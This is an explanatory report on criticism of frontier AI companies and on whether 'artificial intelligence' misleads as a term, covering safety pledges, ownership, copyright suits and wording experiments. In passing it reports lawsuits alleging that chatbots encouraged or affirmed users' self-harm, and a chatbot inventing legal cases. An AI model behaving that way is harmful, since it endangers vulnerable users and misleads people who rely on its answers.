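# Criticism of frontier AI companies: complaints about conduct and complaints about the word "AI"

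## Who are the frontier AI companies, and what are they accused of?

Frontier AI companies train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and there are others in China and France. One complaint is about their conduct: critics accuse them of weakening safety promises, exaggerating claims, concentrating too much power in a few hands and harming particular people. Another is that their products are not intelligent, so the name "artificial intelligence" misleads the public. The same critic often makes both complaints at once, so it is easy to answer one and think the other has been answered too.

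### What the companies make

The core product is a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on such models. These models are general-purpose, so the same one can summarise a contract and write computer code, whereas a chess program only plays chess.

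Developers produce these abilities by training the model, not by programming them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages. First, workers collect and clean an enormous amount of text and other material, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the developer runs the model through billions or trillions of examples, and when the output is wrong an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts connect to one another. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by asking people to rate answers and then adjusting the weights towards the answers they prefer. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which partly explains why there are few frontier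 AI companies.

Bengio and colleagues also distinguish the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while OpenAI's ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. A complaint about a chatbot can therefore concern how the company trained the model or how it designed the product, and the two may need different fixes.

An agent is a model that has tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little human input. For example, it can buy a plane ticket on an airline's website instead of just listing flights as a chatbot would. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives examples such as creating files, taking actions on the web and delegating tasks to other agents. An agent's mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's because it may act before anyone has read its output.

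Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and the company cannot take back copies that have been downloaded. A closed model's weights stay on the company's own computers or its partners', and customers pay to send requests to the model. An open-weight model is not necessarily fully open source, since the company may still keep the training data and code private.

A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its models for dangerous abilities and for what it will do if it finds them. Under most frameworks, if a model reaches a capability threshold (say, it could give real help to someone making a biological weapon), the company must add stronger safeguards or halt. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework. Several of the complaints below arise because the companies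 write these documents themselves and can rewrite them.

### The main companies

Which companies count as frontier companies is a matter of judgement. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, chose nine for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades their safety practice. It considered a public leaderboard of models and which companies were still investing heavily, and it required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek although the company had no model in the top ten at the time. The table lists those nine and Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 model came out in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion learned parameters. Its promoters call it the world's largest open-weight model, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

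| Company | Home | Main models or products | Ownership, December 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude | Listed | Closed |
| OpenAI | US | ChatGPT, GPT models | Private | Mostly closed |
| Google DeepMind | UK and US | Gemini | Part of Alphabet, listed | Mostly closed |
| Meta | US | Assistants in its social apps, Llama models | Listed | Mixed |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | US | Grok | Part of SpaceX, listed | Mostly closed |
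| Alibaba Cloud | China | Qwen | Part of Alibaba, listed | Mixed |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek models | Private | Mostly open |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Private | Mostly open |
| Z.ai | China | GLM | Listed | Mostly open |
| Mistral | France | Mistral models | Private | Mostly open |

The companies earn money in broadly similar ways. Consumers pay for subscriptions, businesses pay based on usage, and the larger companies also build the models into search, social media or cloud services they already offer.

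Ownership changed quickly in 2026. SpaceX took over xAI in February and listed its shares in June. A month later the AI business took the name SpaceXAI, though many critics still use the old one (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). Anthropic listed on 19 November. It raised $107.3 billion from the offering and a private sale of shares, the largest such sum on record, and its opening price valued it at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). OpenAI valued itself at $852 billion in March (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO*), and its finance chief has since told staff that it will list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). The Chinese start-ups are worth far less. In early September, China Money Network put DeepSeek at about $74 billion,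 Z.ai at $66 billion and Moonshot at $50 billion.

A listing matters to critics because a listed company has to publish accounts and risk disclosures, and securities law penalises false statements in them. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose, so critics can hold it to its stated purpose of developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity" (Anthropic, 2026).

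The difference between open and closed weights complicates the argument about power. Olson (2026) points out in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that Chinese start-ups made most of the best open models, and that some American businesses use them to save money and avoid depending on a supplier that may one day compete with them. Restricting those models in the name of safety would therefore also remove a cheap rival to the closed ones.

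### The complaints

The main complaints, with the people who make them, are these:

- Safety researchers say that the companies are racing to build systems which their own leaders call dangerous; one of them, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risk of human extinction, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, recount.
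- Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute object that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models come close to a danger line.
- David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, dismisses the companies' calls for oversight as an attempt at regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the companies they should restrain.
- Sceptics suspect that the warnings of catastrophe are themselves good for business, and the question of what the companies stand to gain from them opens ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).
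- Competition officials in the United States, Britain and the European Union have examined the deals that tie AI developers to the largest cloud companies, out of concern that a handful of firms could control both the models and the computers they run on.
- Some investors share the worry about power, among them Gavin Baker, who wrote, in words that Olson quotes, "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence".
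- Other financial critics think the shares cost too much: the research firm New Constructs said in October that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion.
- Authors say that the companies copied their books to train models without permission or payment, and the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, has sued OpenAI over it.
- Parents and other relatives have sued OpenAI, Google and others over suicides, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm.
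- Labour groups object to low pay and distressing work for the people who label and filter training data, and to the prospect of employers replacing staff with software.
- Rights groups object to surveillance and military uses, and the Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among companies that once banned military applications and have since reversed course.
- Some linguists, such as Emily Bender, co-author of the book *The AI Con*, say that the term "artificial intelligence" and verbs like "thinks" lead people to credit software with a mind.

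These accusations do not add up to a single case. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. Its preamble puts Anthropic's rivals in the same race but singles out Anthropic because the company presents itself as the safe one. The signatories include Nate Soares, who has argued that superintelligent AI would kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods; Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible; and Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Authors Guild. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said the signatories "disagree on almost everything". Their range of views is good evidence of distrust but much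 weaker evidence for any one charge, because Soares and Verdon can hardly want the same thing done. Two leaders of the Future of Life Institute also signed, so the institute is a party to the dispute as well as a grader of the companies.

### What a complaint needs

No one can judge a complaint unless it identifies an act, a standard that the act breaches, evidence that the act took place, and a remedy.

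Critics accuse Anthropic, for example, of weakening its safety pledges. The act, according to the Center for AI Safety, was dropping the commitments to pause unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The standard is the earlier version of the policy, together with the ordinary expectation that companies keep their public promises. The evidence is the text of the two versions, which readers can compare. The Future of Life Institute's proposed remedy is to reverse the change. A complaint with all four parts can still fail. A company might answer that a promise to stop alone makes no sense once rivals refuse to stop. The company would then be conceding the act but disputing the standard, so critics would need to defend the standard rather than prove the act again.

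Other complaints lack a specific act or a standard for judging it. *The MisAnthropic Statement* calls on people to reject a "reckless attempt to amass power". Companies may lawfully raise money, hire and lobby, so a critic making this charge has to say which step went too far and by what standard. New Constructs' valuation is a forecast of what a business is worth, and it would become an accusation only if somebody showed that the company had misled the buyers of its shares.

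The choice of standard also determines which companies a critic can accuse. According to the Future of Life Institute, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have no published safety framework, so critics cannot accuse them of weakening one. If critics judged companies only by broken promises, the company that promised least would look best. A fair comparison needs at least one standard that applies to every company, such as a law or a basic duty of care, as well as the standards each company wrote for itself.

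Evidence is often the hardest part of a complaint to supply, sometimes because the company keeps the relevant documents private. The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, that companies control what they disclose, and that it cannot check their individual claims. When a company withholds documents, critics have reason to demand disclosure, but not proof of what they suspect the documents contain.

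The critics want different remedies. Authors may want payment and a licence, while a bereaved family may want damages and a change to the product. Soares wants the companies to stop.

### The replacement test

Complaints about conduct and complaints about the word "AI" often appear in the same sentence. Replacing "AI" with a neutral description such as "this software", then asking whether a complaint remains, helps to separate them. This replacement test is this report's own and has no standing in law or scholarship.

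Suppose a novelist writes, "They copied my book to build their AI, and it isn't even intelligent." If we replace "their AI" with "this software", the complaint about copying is unchanged, but the remark about intelligence is no longer an accusation, since nobody promised that the software would be intelligent. The novelist's case can therefore go ahead without a ruling on what intelligence is, though this test can't establish whether the company copied the book or whether the law allowed it to.

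The test gives the wrong result when the word "AI" itself deceives someone. For example, a fund might tell investors it picks shares with AI when it uses an ordinary spreadsheet. Replacing "AI" with "software" would make the claim true, but the investors would still have paid for something they did not get.

Replacing the word "AI" also fails where a legal right depends on it. The European Union's AI Act attaches duties to products that meet its definition of an "AI system", so a person's protection can depend on whether a product fits that definition. A critic who replaces the term drops the question the court has to decide. In cases like these, the critic should keep the word and show who relied on it or what right depends on it.

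## Is "artificial intelligence" a marketing term?

Bender and other critics call "artificial intelligence" a marketing term. The term's origin partly supports them, because John McCarthy, an American mathematician, chose it in 1955 for a funding application. But researchers and lawmakers have since used it for other purposes, and a name chosen to attract money can still refer to something real.

### Where the name came from

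McCarthy taught at Dartmouth College. He, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories wanted to bring ten people there for two months in the summer of 1956. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe any feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The four hoped to find out how machines could use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve problems that only humans could solve at the time. Their seven topics ranged from networks of artificial neurons to the amount of computing a problem needs and the role of randomness in creativity. These topics had little in common technically, and only the conjecture connected them.

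The phrase was older than McCarthy's workshop. Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"* (2023), a post on a linguistics blog, traces it to a 1792 edition of commentaries on Euclid, where it meant something like expert understanding. By 1907 a writer on the aristocracy was using it for a kind of unnatural trickery. McCarthy and his colleagues put no quotation marks around it, so they may have thought its meaning was obvious. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), McCarthy recalled that he had to call the workshop something and vaguely felt he had heard the phrase before, though he never managed to track it down.

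McCarthy (1988) had earlier given a more pointed reason. In a review of the book *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that he invented the term partly to escape association with cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines. He thought cybernetics concentrated too much on analog feedback, in which a machine keeps adjusting itself to its own measured results. He also wanted to avoid having to either accept the founder of cybernetics, Norbert Wiener, as a guru or argue with him. In *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna attribute the break with Wiener to personal differences and leave out the technical disagreement.

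Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, adds a financial motive, arguing that McCarthy needed a name that would tie together diverse problems and appeal to a funder. This is plausible, since people who apply for grants want an attractive title. McCarthy and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500, and it gave them $7,500. However, the evidence is circumstantial. McCarthy did not mention the funder when he explained the name, and he had another practical reason to choose an explicit one. He and Shannon had been collecting papers for a volume called *Automata Studies*, and he was disappointed when several contributors wrote about automata (abstract models of machines) instead of intelligence. A more explicit name might have drawn the people he wanted. Still, the fact that he did not mention the funder does not rule out a financial motive,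 because he was recalling events from thirty and fifty years earlier and called the quarrel with cybernetics only "one of the reasons".

Even if Bender is right about the money, the term could still refer to something real. According to the Icelandic sagas, Erik the Red named Greenland to attract settlers. The name advertised an island mostly covered in ice, but it refers to a real island. Some critics of the term "artificial intelligence" accept this point. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) say that the term does not fail to refer in the way that "the present King of France" does. They object to the gap between what people ordinarily mean by "intelligence" and what the systems do.

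### What the term covers now

Bender accepts that "artificial intelligence" is the name of a research field. The field has had an international conference since 1969, and its researchers work on problems such as image processing, speech, planning and theorem proving. Some write rules by hand, while others design programs that extract patterns from data.

The name of a field need not describe its objects literally. Organic chemistry covers plastics, and nobody takes that to mean plastics were once alive. McCarthy was interested in how computers could do certain tasks, and he looked at human behaviour only for clues. When an interviewer in 2007 spoke of computers imitating intelligence, McCarthy objected to the word "imitate". He related intelligence to the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism did them. In that sense, calling a program intelligent is a claim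 about its performance that other people can check.

Companies have used the term "artificial intelligence" less consistently than researchers. Bender and Hanna point out in *The AI Con* that firms selling speech synthesis, machine translation and image processing avoided the label during the last "AI winter", a period when research money was scarce. They adopted it in the 2010s, after deep learning, a way of finding patterns in very large amounts of data, had become practical and attracted investors' attention. This supports the marketing charge better than anything that happened in 1955, because sellers applied the label to the same kinds of product only once it had commercial value. But it is evidence about product labels, and researchers kept the name for their conferences and journals during the AI winter too.

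Lawmakers need a meaning that does not change with the market. Several have borrowed from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

| Definition | What counts as AI | What is notable |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2023 revision | A machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | The OECD added "content" after text and image generators had spread |
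| EU AI Act, Article 3, 2024 | Nearly the same, with varying levels of autonomy and possible adaptation after deployment | An explanatory recital leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people |
| US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, 2020 | A machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define | It does not mention generated content |
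| US defence authorisation act for 2019 | Several kinds of system, including any that people design to think or act like a human | Designing for likeness to humans is enough |

The European definition does not require a mind. The recital describes "infers" as a technical process in which the system works out outputs from inputs or derives a model from data. Bender and Hanna point out that nobody sells calculators as AI, even though they are far better than people at arithmetic, and conclude that the label depends on a claim of similarity to humans. The European definition provides a simpler explanation, that calculators follow fixed rules instead of inferring.

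Still, the legal and scientific meanings do not match. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude from the legal definition of AI a traditional chess program that searches through moves and scores positions with hand-written rules. Yet a student on McCarthy's AI project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote a program to solve chess problems, and everyone involved considered it AI research. Bender is therefore right that a discussion of AI without a working definition can become incoherent. People can avoid this by defining the term, as the statutes do, without having to abandon it.

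### Does the label cover one technology or many?

Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" refers to no coherent set of technologies and never has. People apply it to programs that predict the shape of a protein, play chess, translate, transcribe speech, recommend films, match photographs of faces and generate text. Bender and Hanna sort the products into five kinds of automation:

- making consequential decisions, such as who gets bail or a loan;
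- classifying inputs, such as photographs or web users;
- recommending things to buy or watch;
- transcribing or translating;
- generating text and images.

Some critics of the term "artificial intelligence" suggest talking about "automation" instead and asking what exactly a system automates. This is good advice for anyone judging whether a loan-screening program is fair, since that requires quite different evidence from judging a translation program.

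The variety is not in itself an objection to the label, since "vehicle" covers both bicycles and ferries. But Bender also writes that if one piece of technology could fold proteins, play chess, translate and answer questions, it would look like something that learns flexibly, whereas in reality "these are all separate systems", each purpose-built.

"Artificial intelligence" is a marketing term for much of what companies sell under that name. A face-matching program, for example, cannot do unrelated tasks such as translating a letter. This criticism does not apply to the frontier AI companies' large language models, which are general-purpose.

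A result from November 2026 makes the claim even harder to defend. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and biologists who want a new protein that sticks to a chosen target have usually relied on specialist models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's general-purpose models designed protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reports that GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, and specialist models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose the candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist model, reported 19%. The percentages come from separate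 experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that the general model had overtaken the specialist one at this task.

Other tests went better. GPT-6 models redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new sequences bound. On MotifBench, a computer-scored test of building proteins around a required feature, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the standard, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

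Bender could fairly reply that specialist models did part of the work in the first laboratory test. She could also say that GPT-6 has one purpose, generating text, and that OpenAI has merely found more uses for the text. But if generating text and code is enough to translate a letter and design a protein that binds in a laboratory, one technology handles very different domains, which she called an illusion.

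Bender distinguishes three kinds of generality: a system that works on examples it has not seen, an algorithm that developers can train separately for different tasks, and a hoped-for machine that learns as flexibly as people do. None of these exactly describes a frontier model, which developers train once and which then performs many tasks without needing to learn like a person. The EU AI Act calls this a "general-purpose AI model" and sets specific duties for the companies that supply one.

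The argument therefore counts against anyone who uses "AI" to blur real differences. For example, if a company sells a face-matching program to the police, GPT-6's work on proteins is not evidence that the program recognises faces.

### Do other products borrow the chatbot's fluency?

Bender and Hanna think this sort of borrowing happens all the time, without anyone having to state it. If people imagine that the sharpening tool in their photo software is the same thing as a chatbot that answers questions on any topic, they argue, both seem cleverer than either would alone. People may then accept automation where they should hesitate, such as in deciding who gets social benefits or who is likely to reoffend.

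The argument has three steps: people treat fluent language as a sign of intelligence, the shared label leads them to connect the chatbot with other products, and they therefore trust those products more. The first step has good support, which the next part of this section describes. The other two are reasonable guesses, but Bender and Hanna offer no test of whether the label changes anyone's trust in a benefits program. (Experiments on wording come under "Does the word 'AI' mislead people?") Bender does note that worldwide investment in AI reached $252.3 billion in 2024, and that AI companies took 64% of the money American start-ups raised in the first half of 2025. This gives sellers a motive to use the label, but investors may have invested because they expected the products to work.

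Some of Bender and Hanna's own examples fit the argument badly. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because a search of 49 million photographs had wrongly matched his driving-licence picture to a still from a video of a theft. His complaint would be just as strong if the product were called "face-matching software" instead of AI. That August, thousands of British students who could not sit their exams got grades from a formula that took account of earlier results at their schools, and the authorities withdrew the grades after protests. Both happened more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the fluency of modern chatbots cannot explain them. The officials trusted a computer's output too much, as people did long before anyone called it AI.

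The criticism holds only against particular sales pitches. If a vendor tells a welfare office that its fraud detector is reliable because "AI" now passes difficult exams, that is evidence about a different product. The welfare office should ask for the fraud detector's own error rate.

### Does the name imply a mind?

According to Bender, chatbots seem to have minds because of how people understand each other. To work out what a speaker means, listeners consider what the speaker knows and believes as well as the words. Bender argues that people do the same by reflex with a chatbot's text, and so imagine a speaker who is not there.

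Her main example is ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. It followed simple rules and might, for example, swap "I" and "you" in a user's statement, add a stock phrase and return the result as a question. In its best-known version it played a psychotherapist, because therapists of one school can keep a conversation going without knowing much about the world. Weizenbaum expected people to stop believing that the program understood them once they saw its rules. He was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

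ELIZA is much stronger evidence about the effect of conversation than about the effect of the term "artificial intelligence". The secretary was responding to a program that seemed to listen, and she would probably have responded the same way if Weizenbaum had called it "text processing". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on why people see machines as human-like. It distinguishes between users attributing feelings to a chatbot and design choices that can invite them to do so, such as giving it a name, a voice, emotional language and the habit of calling itself "I". A critic who worries about people seeing minds in software could ask for changes to those features, which would probably do more good than changing the label.

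The label does suggest a comparison with people, though, and most buyers today have not read McCarthy's later remarks about Martians. McCarthy may have cared only about tasks, but he and his colleagues invited the comparison from the beginning. They listed abilities that only humans had at the time and speculated about whether randomness separates creative thinking from merely competent thinking.

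Bender also objects to the idea of intelligence, which she describes as ill-defined and rooted in race science and attempts to rank people by a single number. That history is a good reason to distrust rankings of people, but it has no bearing on whether a program can translate a contract. The word "intelligence" can be useful without an agreed definition, just as "health" is useful to doctors without one.

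If a company tells customers that its chatbot understands them or cares about them, a critic can challenge that statement directly. Freire and colleagues recommend taking such claims one capacity at a time, because evidence that a system can plan is not evidence that it can feel. (The harder question, including the argument that language models are only "stochastic parrots", belongs under "Does it matter whether the systems really understand?")

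### Does the label hide workers and shift blame?

Bender argues that people do much of the work that companies selling AI would like buyers to credit to the software or its engineers. She cites a 2020 estimate by the research firm Cognilytica that preparing data accounts for about 80% of the effort of making a machine-learning product. People write the original text, label the examples, rate the answers and sometimes do the job the machine is supposed to do. Her examples include Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops, where workers in India handled a payment system that customers thought was automatic, according to a report she cites.

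A seller misleads buyers by claiming that a machine does a job when workers secretly do it. The false claim is about automation, so the charge would be the same if a shop's sign had said "automatic checkout" and never mentioned AI. If the company is open about its workers, the charge of deception no longer applies, though the workers may still have a complaint about their pay, which comes under "Who is harmed by how the systems are built and used?" Most product names leave out the workers, and people don't usually see a name like "washing machine" as an attempt to hide the people in the factory.

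Bender's argument about blame is better. She argues that when officials let a program decide, it becomes harder to say who is responsible. She draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who gave four reasons for this in 1996: many people contribute to the system, software companies deny liability in their licences, people accept bugs as normal, and it is easy to blame the computer. Only the last has much to do with how people talk about computers, and people were blaming computers before the current enthusiasm for AI.

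The way people talk does sometimes help them avoid blame. In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, announced that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide on public contracts, to prevent corruption. Bender argues that if the decisions are mechanical, a fixed procedure could make them, and if they need judgement, the people elected to exercise it are avoiding their duty. Described without the human title, the plan is for the government to let software choose who gets public contracts, which raises the question of which official will answer for the choice. The word "minister" makes it sound as if somebody already has that job. Here a critic can object to both the wording and the conduct, and can ask that a named person be required to sign and defend each decision.

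People can also blame the wrong person. Bender cites researcher Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for how safety drivers, pilots and technicians take the blame for automated systems they barely control, while the larger organisation escapes it. The victims in those cases need access to the system's records and a fair division of liability, and renaming the system would give them neither.

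### Words with two meanings

LaCroix and Mallory, philosophers at Durham University, and Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, criticize what is called strategic polysemy. A speaker uses a word that has both a narrow technical sense and a richer everyday one, gains from the everyday sense, and can retreat to the technical one when somebody objects. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslighting". In their view, it does not require an intention to deceive, only that the misunderstanding is foreseeable and benefits the speaker's institution.

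**Hallucination** ordinarily means seeing or hearing something that is not there. In AI research it now means a false or invented output, such as a citation to an article that does not exist. LaCroix and colleagues object that a language model has no senses, and that it produces such a citation in the same way as everything else, by generating likely text. Researchers used the word in other ways before settling on this meaning. In 1982 it described a program's complete misreadings of a text, given without any sign of error, and some image researchers later used it for useful invented detail.

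"Hallucination" is an odd example of a marketing term, because few companies would choose to advertise a symptom of illness. The word benefits them indirectly, because it sounds like a passing episode in an otherwise sound mind when the customer has a defective product. In 2023 the lawyer Steven Schwartz gave a court a brief with precedents he had found through ChatGPT, and some of the cases did not exist. The court fined him. "The product invented legal cases" describes the problem better than "the model hallucinated", and it leads more naturally to the question of what warnings OpenAI gave its users.

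**Reasoning.** "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", an influential paper by Wei and colleagues, found that models did better on some problems if they wrote out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before the answer. Despite this title, the paper left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'". This is LaCroix and colleagues' most convincing example, because the same people made the bold claim and the cautious one in the same paper.

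In everyday use, however, "reasoning" covers working something out in steps as well as inner experience, and the steps in a chain of thought can make the answer better. LaCroix and colleagues call the text this method produces "verbose," which makes it sound like padding. OpenAI also used the word "reasoning" for its protein designs, and 35 of them bound to their targets, whatever we call the process that produced them. A critic of a "reasoning model" should ask how often it gets the right answer and whether the steps it displays are the ones that led to that answer.

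The public takes an "aligned" AI system to be one that shares human values, but developers measure alignment with narrower proxies, such as people's ratings of a model's answers. LaCroix and colleagues argue that this lets developers suggest that a system is ethical while committing only to a score on these measures. They add that programmers once called unintended behaviour a bug and fixed it before release.

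"Bug" is not quite the right replacement, because a language model's behaviour comes from training and there may be no faulty line of code to correct. A separate word is useful, but of the three words, "aligned" could do the most damage if misunderstood. A hospital that buys a system because the company calls it "well aligned" may take that as a promise about safety. The company should say which tests it ran, how often the system failed them and what they did not cover.

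The theory of strategic polysemy is most convincing when a critic can show that the same speaker uses a term's broad meaning to promote their work and its narrow meaning to deflect criticism. LaCroix and colleagues seldom show this. The broad meaning of "hallucination" comes mostly from newspaper headlines and the narrow one from researchers, who have different interests from the headline writers. LaCroix and colleagues reply that researchers can foresee the headlines and should choose other words. That is fair advice, but the accusation is too broad, because it would apply to almost any technical term that began in ordinary speech.

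They accept that some metaphors are useful. Researchers borrowed "reward" from psychology for programs that learn by trial and error, and the resulting mathematics later helped neuroscientists explain how certain brain cells signal that a reward was better or worse than expected. LaCroix and colleagues think such language was mostly harmless while it stayed among experts, and became risky when companies began selling to everyone. They cite Drew McDermott, a computer scientist who complained in the 1970s about programmers giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He suggested a meaningless label such as G0034, so that the programmer would have to prove that the part understood anything. This is good discipline in a laboratory, but customers would learn nothing from G0034 and need a plain account of what the product does.

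### Willison's defence and apology

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, defended the term "artificial intelligence" in *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence* (January 2024). He admitted that the systems are not intelligent in the way that humans are, and that "spicy autocomplete" is a fairly good analogy for many of them. But he argued that academics had used the term since the 1950s and the public already knew it, while he had to explain "large language model" whenever he wrote it. That phrase was beginning to fit badly as the models learned to handle images. He also thought that debating the nature of intelligence distracted people from concrete problems with the products.

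Willison proposed correcting expectations from science fiction by telling people that ChatGPT is "not AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed label for AI that matches people across most mental work. In 2024 he did not think anyone would contest the statement. This correction is less useful now because the models can do much more and AGI is another vague term, still without an agreed test. It would be clearer to tell customers what a product gets wrong and how often.

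Readers objected, and two days later he apologised. In *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence*, Willison (2024) said that he had attacked a straw man and had been "rude and unfair" to people who spend time arguing that AI is not intelligent. He acknowledged that there are many good arguments against the term. He would keep using it because he preferred to spend his time explaining what the systems can do, but he said this was a personal decision and he should not have implied that others must make the same one. The revision gives up very little of his case, because his reasons supported only the claim that a careful writer can use "AI" without misleading anyone, not the claim that people who object to the term are wasting their time.

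His original post also includes a concise version of the marketing charge from another programmer, Glyph Lefkowitz. Lefkowitz wrote that many marketers and executives use "AI" because laypeople confuse it with fictional machines, which leads investors to expect large profits and users to expect it to solve their problems. But he added that much of the deception is unintentional. When the press, the public and every competitor say "AI", a company that insists on "machine learning" faces a long fight that it will probably lose. A company's use of "AI" may therefore be a deliberate trick or just a convention, so a critic accusing a particular company has to produce the advertisement, show what buyers took it to promise, and compare that with what they got.

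## Does the word "AI" mislead people?

Critics of the term "artificial intelligence" usually argue that it leads people to think the software can do more than it can. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Emily Tucker, who directed the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, gave this risk as a reason in 2022 for dropping the words "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". The campaign group EPIC makes a stronger claim in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*. It accepts that most adults know a chatbot is not a person, but holds that human-like wording subconsciously changes how they see the software.

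Experiments can test such claims, as long as they keep apart some things that critics often run together:

- **The name.** A seller calls a product "AI" instead of "software" or "an algorithm".
- **Anthropomorphic description.** A journalist or a company describes the product with human verbs, as in "the model thinks".
- **Human-like design.** A company builds a chatbot to seem like a person.

A bank's loan-scoring program may be called "AI" even if it never addresses a customer. As with ELIZA, evidence that human-like design affects people doesn't show that the name "AI" does.

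### The name

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues tested the effect of the name most directly in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2022). They described the same decision-making system to everyone and changed only its name, using ten terms including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer" and "sophisticated statistical model". In the first study 397 people rated the system's properties, and in the second 622 people judged its use at work.

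The terms affected people's judgments, but mostly not in the way critics fear. People thought the system was more complex when it was called "artificial intelligence" than when it was called a "computer". They rated the "computer" as more competent, although some later papers report the opposite. The name did not affect whether they thought the system was better than a human. People trusted "artificial intelligence" less than "an algorithm" or "a sophisticated statistical model" when the system evaluated employees' work, but this difference disappeared when it assigned the work.

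Trust may be the wrong measure of whether people overrate a system, since someone could distrust a machine because they think it is too powerful. The ratings comparing the system with humans come closer to measuring this, and they did not change. A more serious limitation is that Langer and colleagues ran their studies before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and "AI" may bring something different to mind now.

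Other early work suggests that the name makes people uneasy. In *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence*, Ragot, Martin and Michaud-Redon found that wording affected how anxious 552 participants felt about the technology. Participants viewed "computers" more favourably than "robots" or "new technologies".

Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, offered people advice on two tasks, predicting share prices and measuring romantic attraction. In two studies, of 115 and 568 people, participants preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot". In the second, they also followed the algorithm's advice more. The researchers measured this with the Weight of Advice, which is usually the distance a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, divided by the distance between that estimate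 and the advice. A score of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

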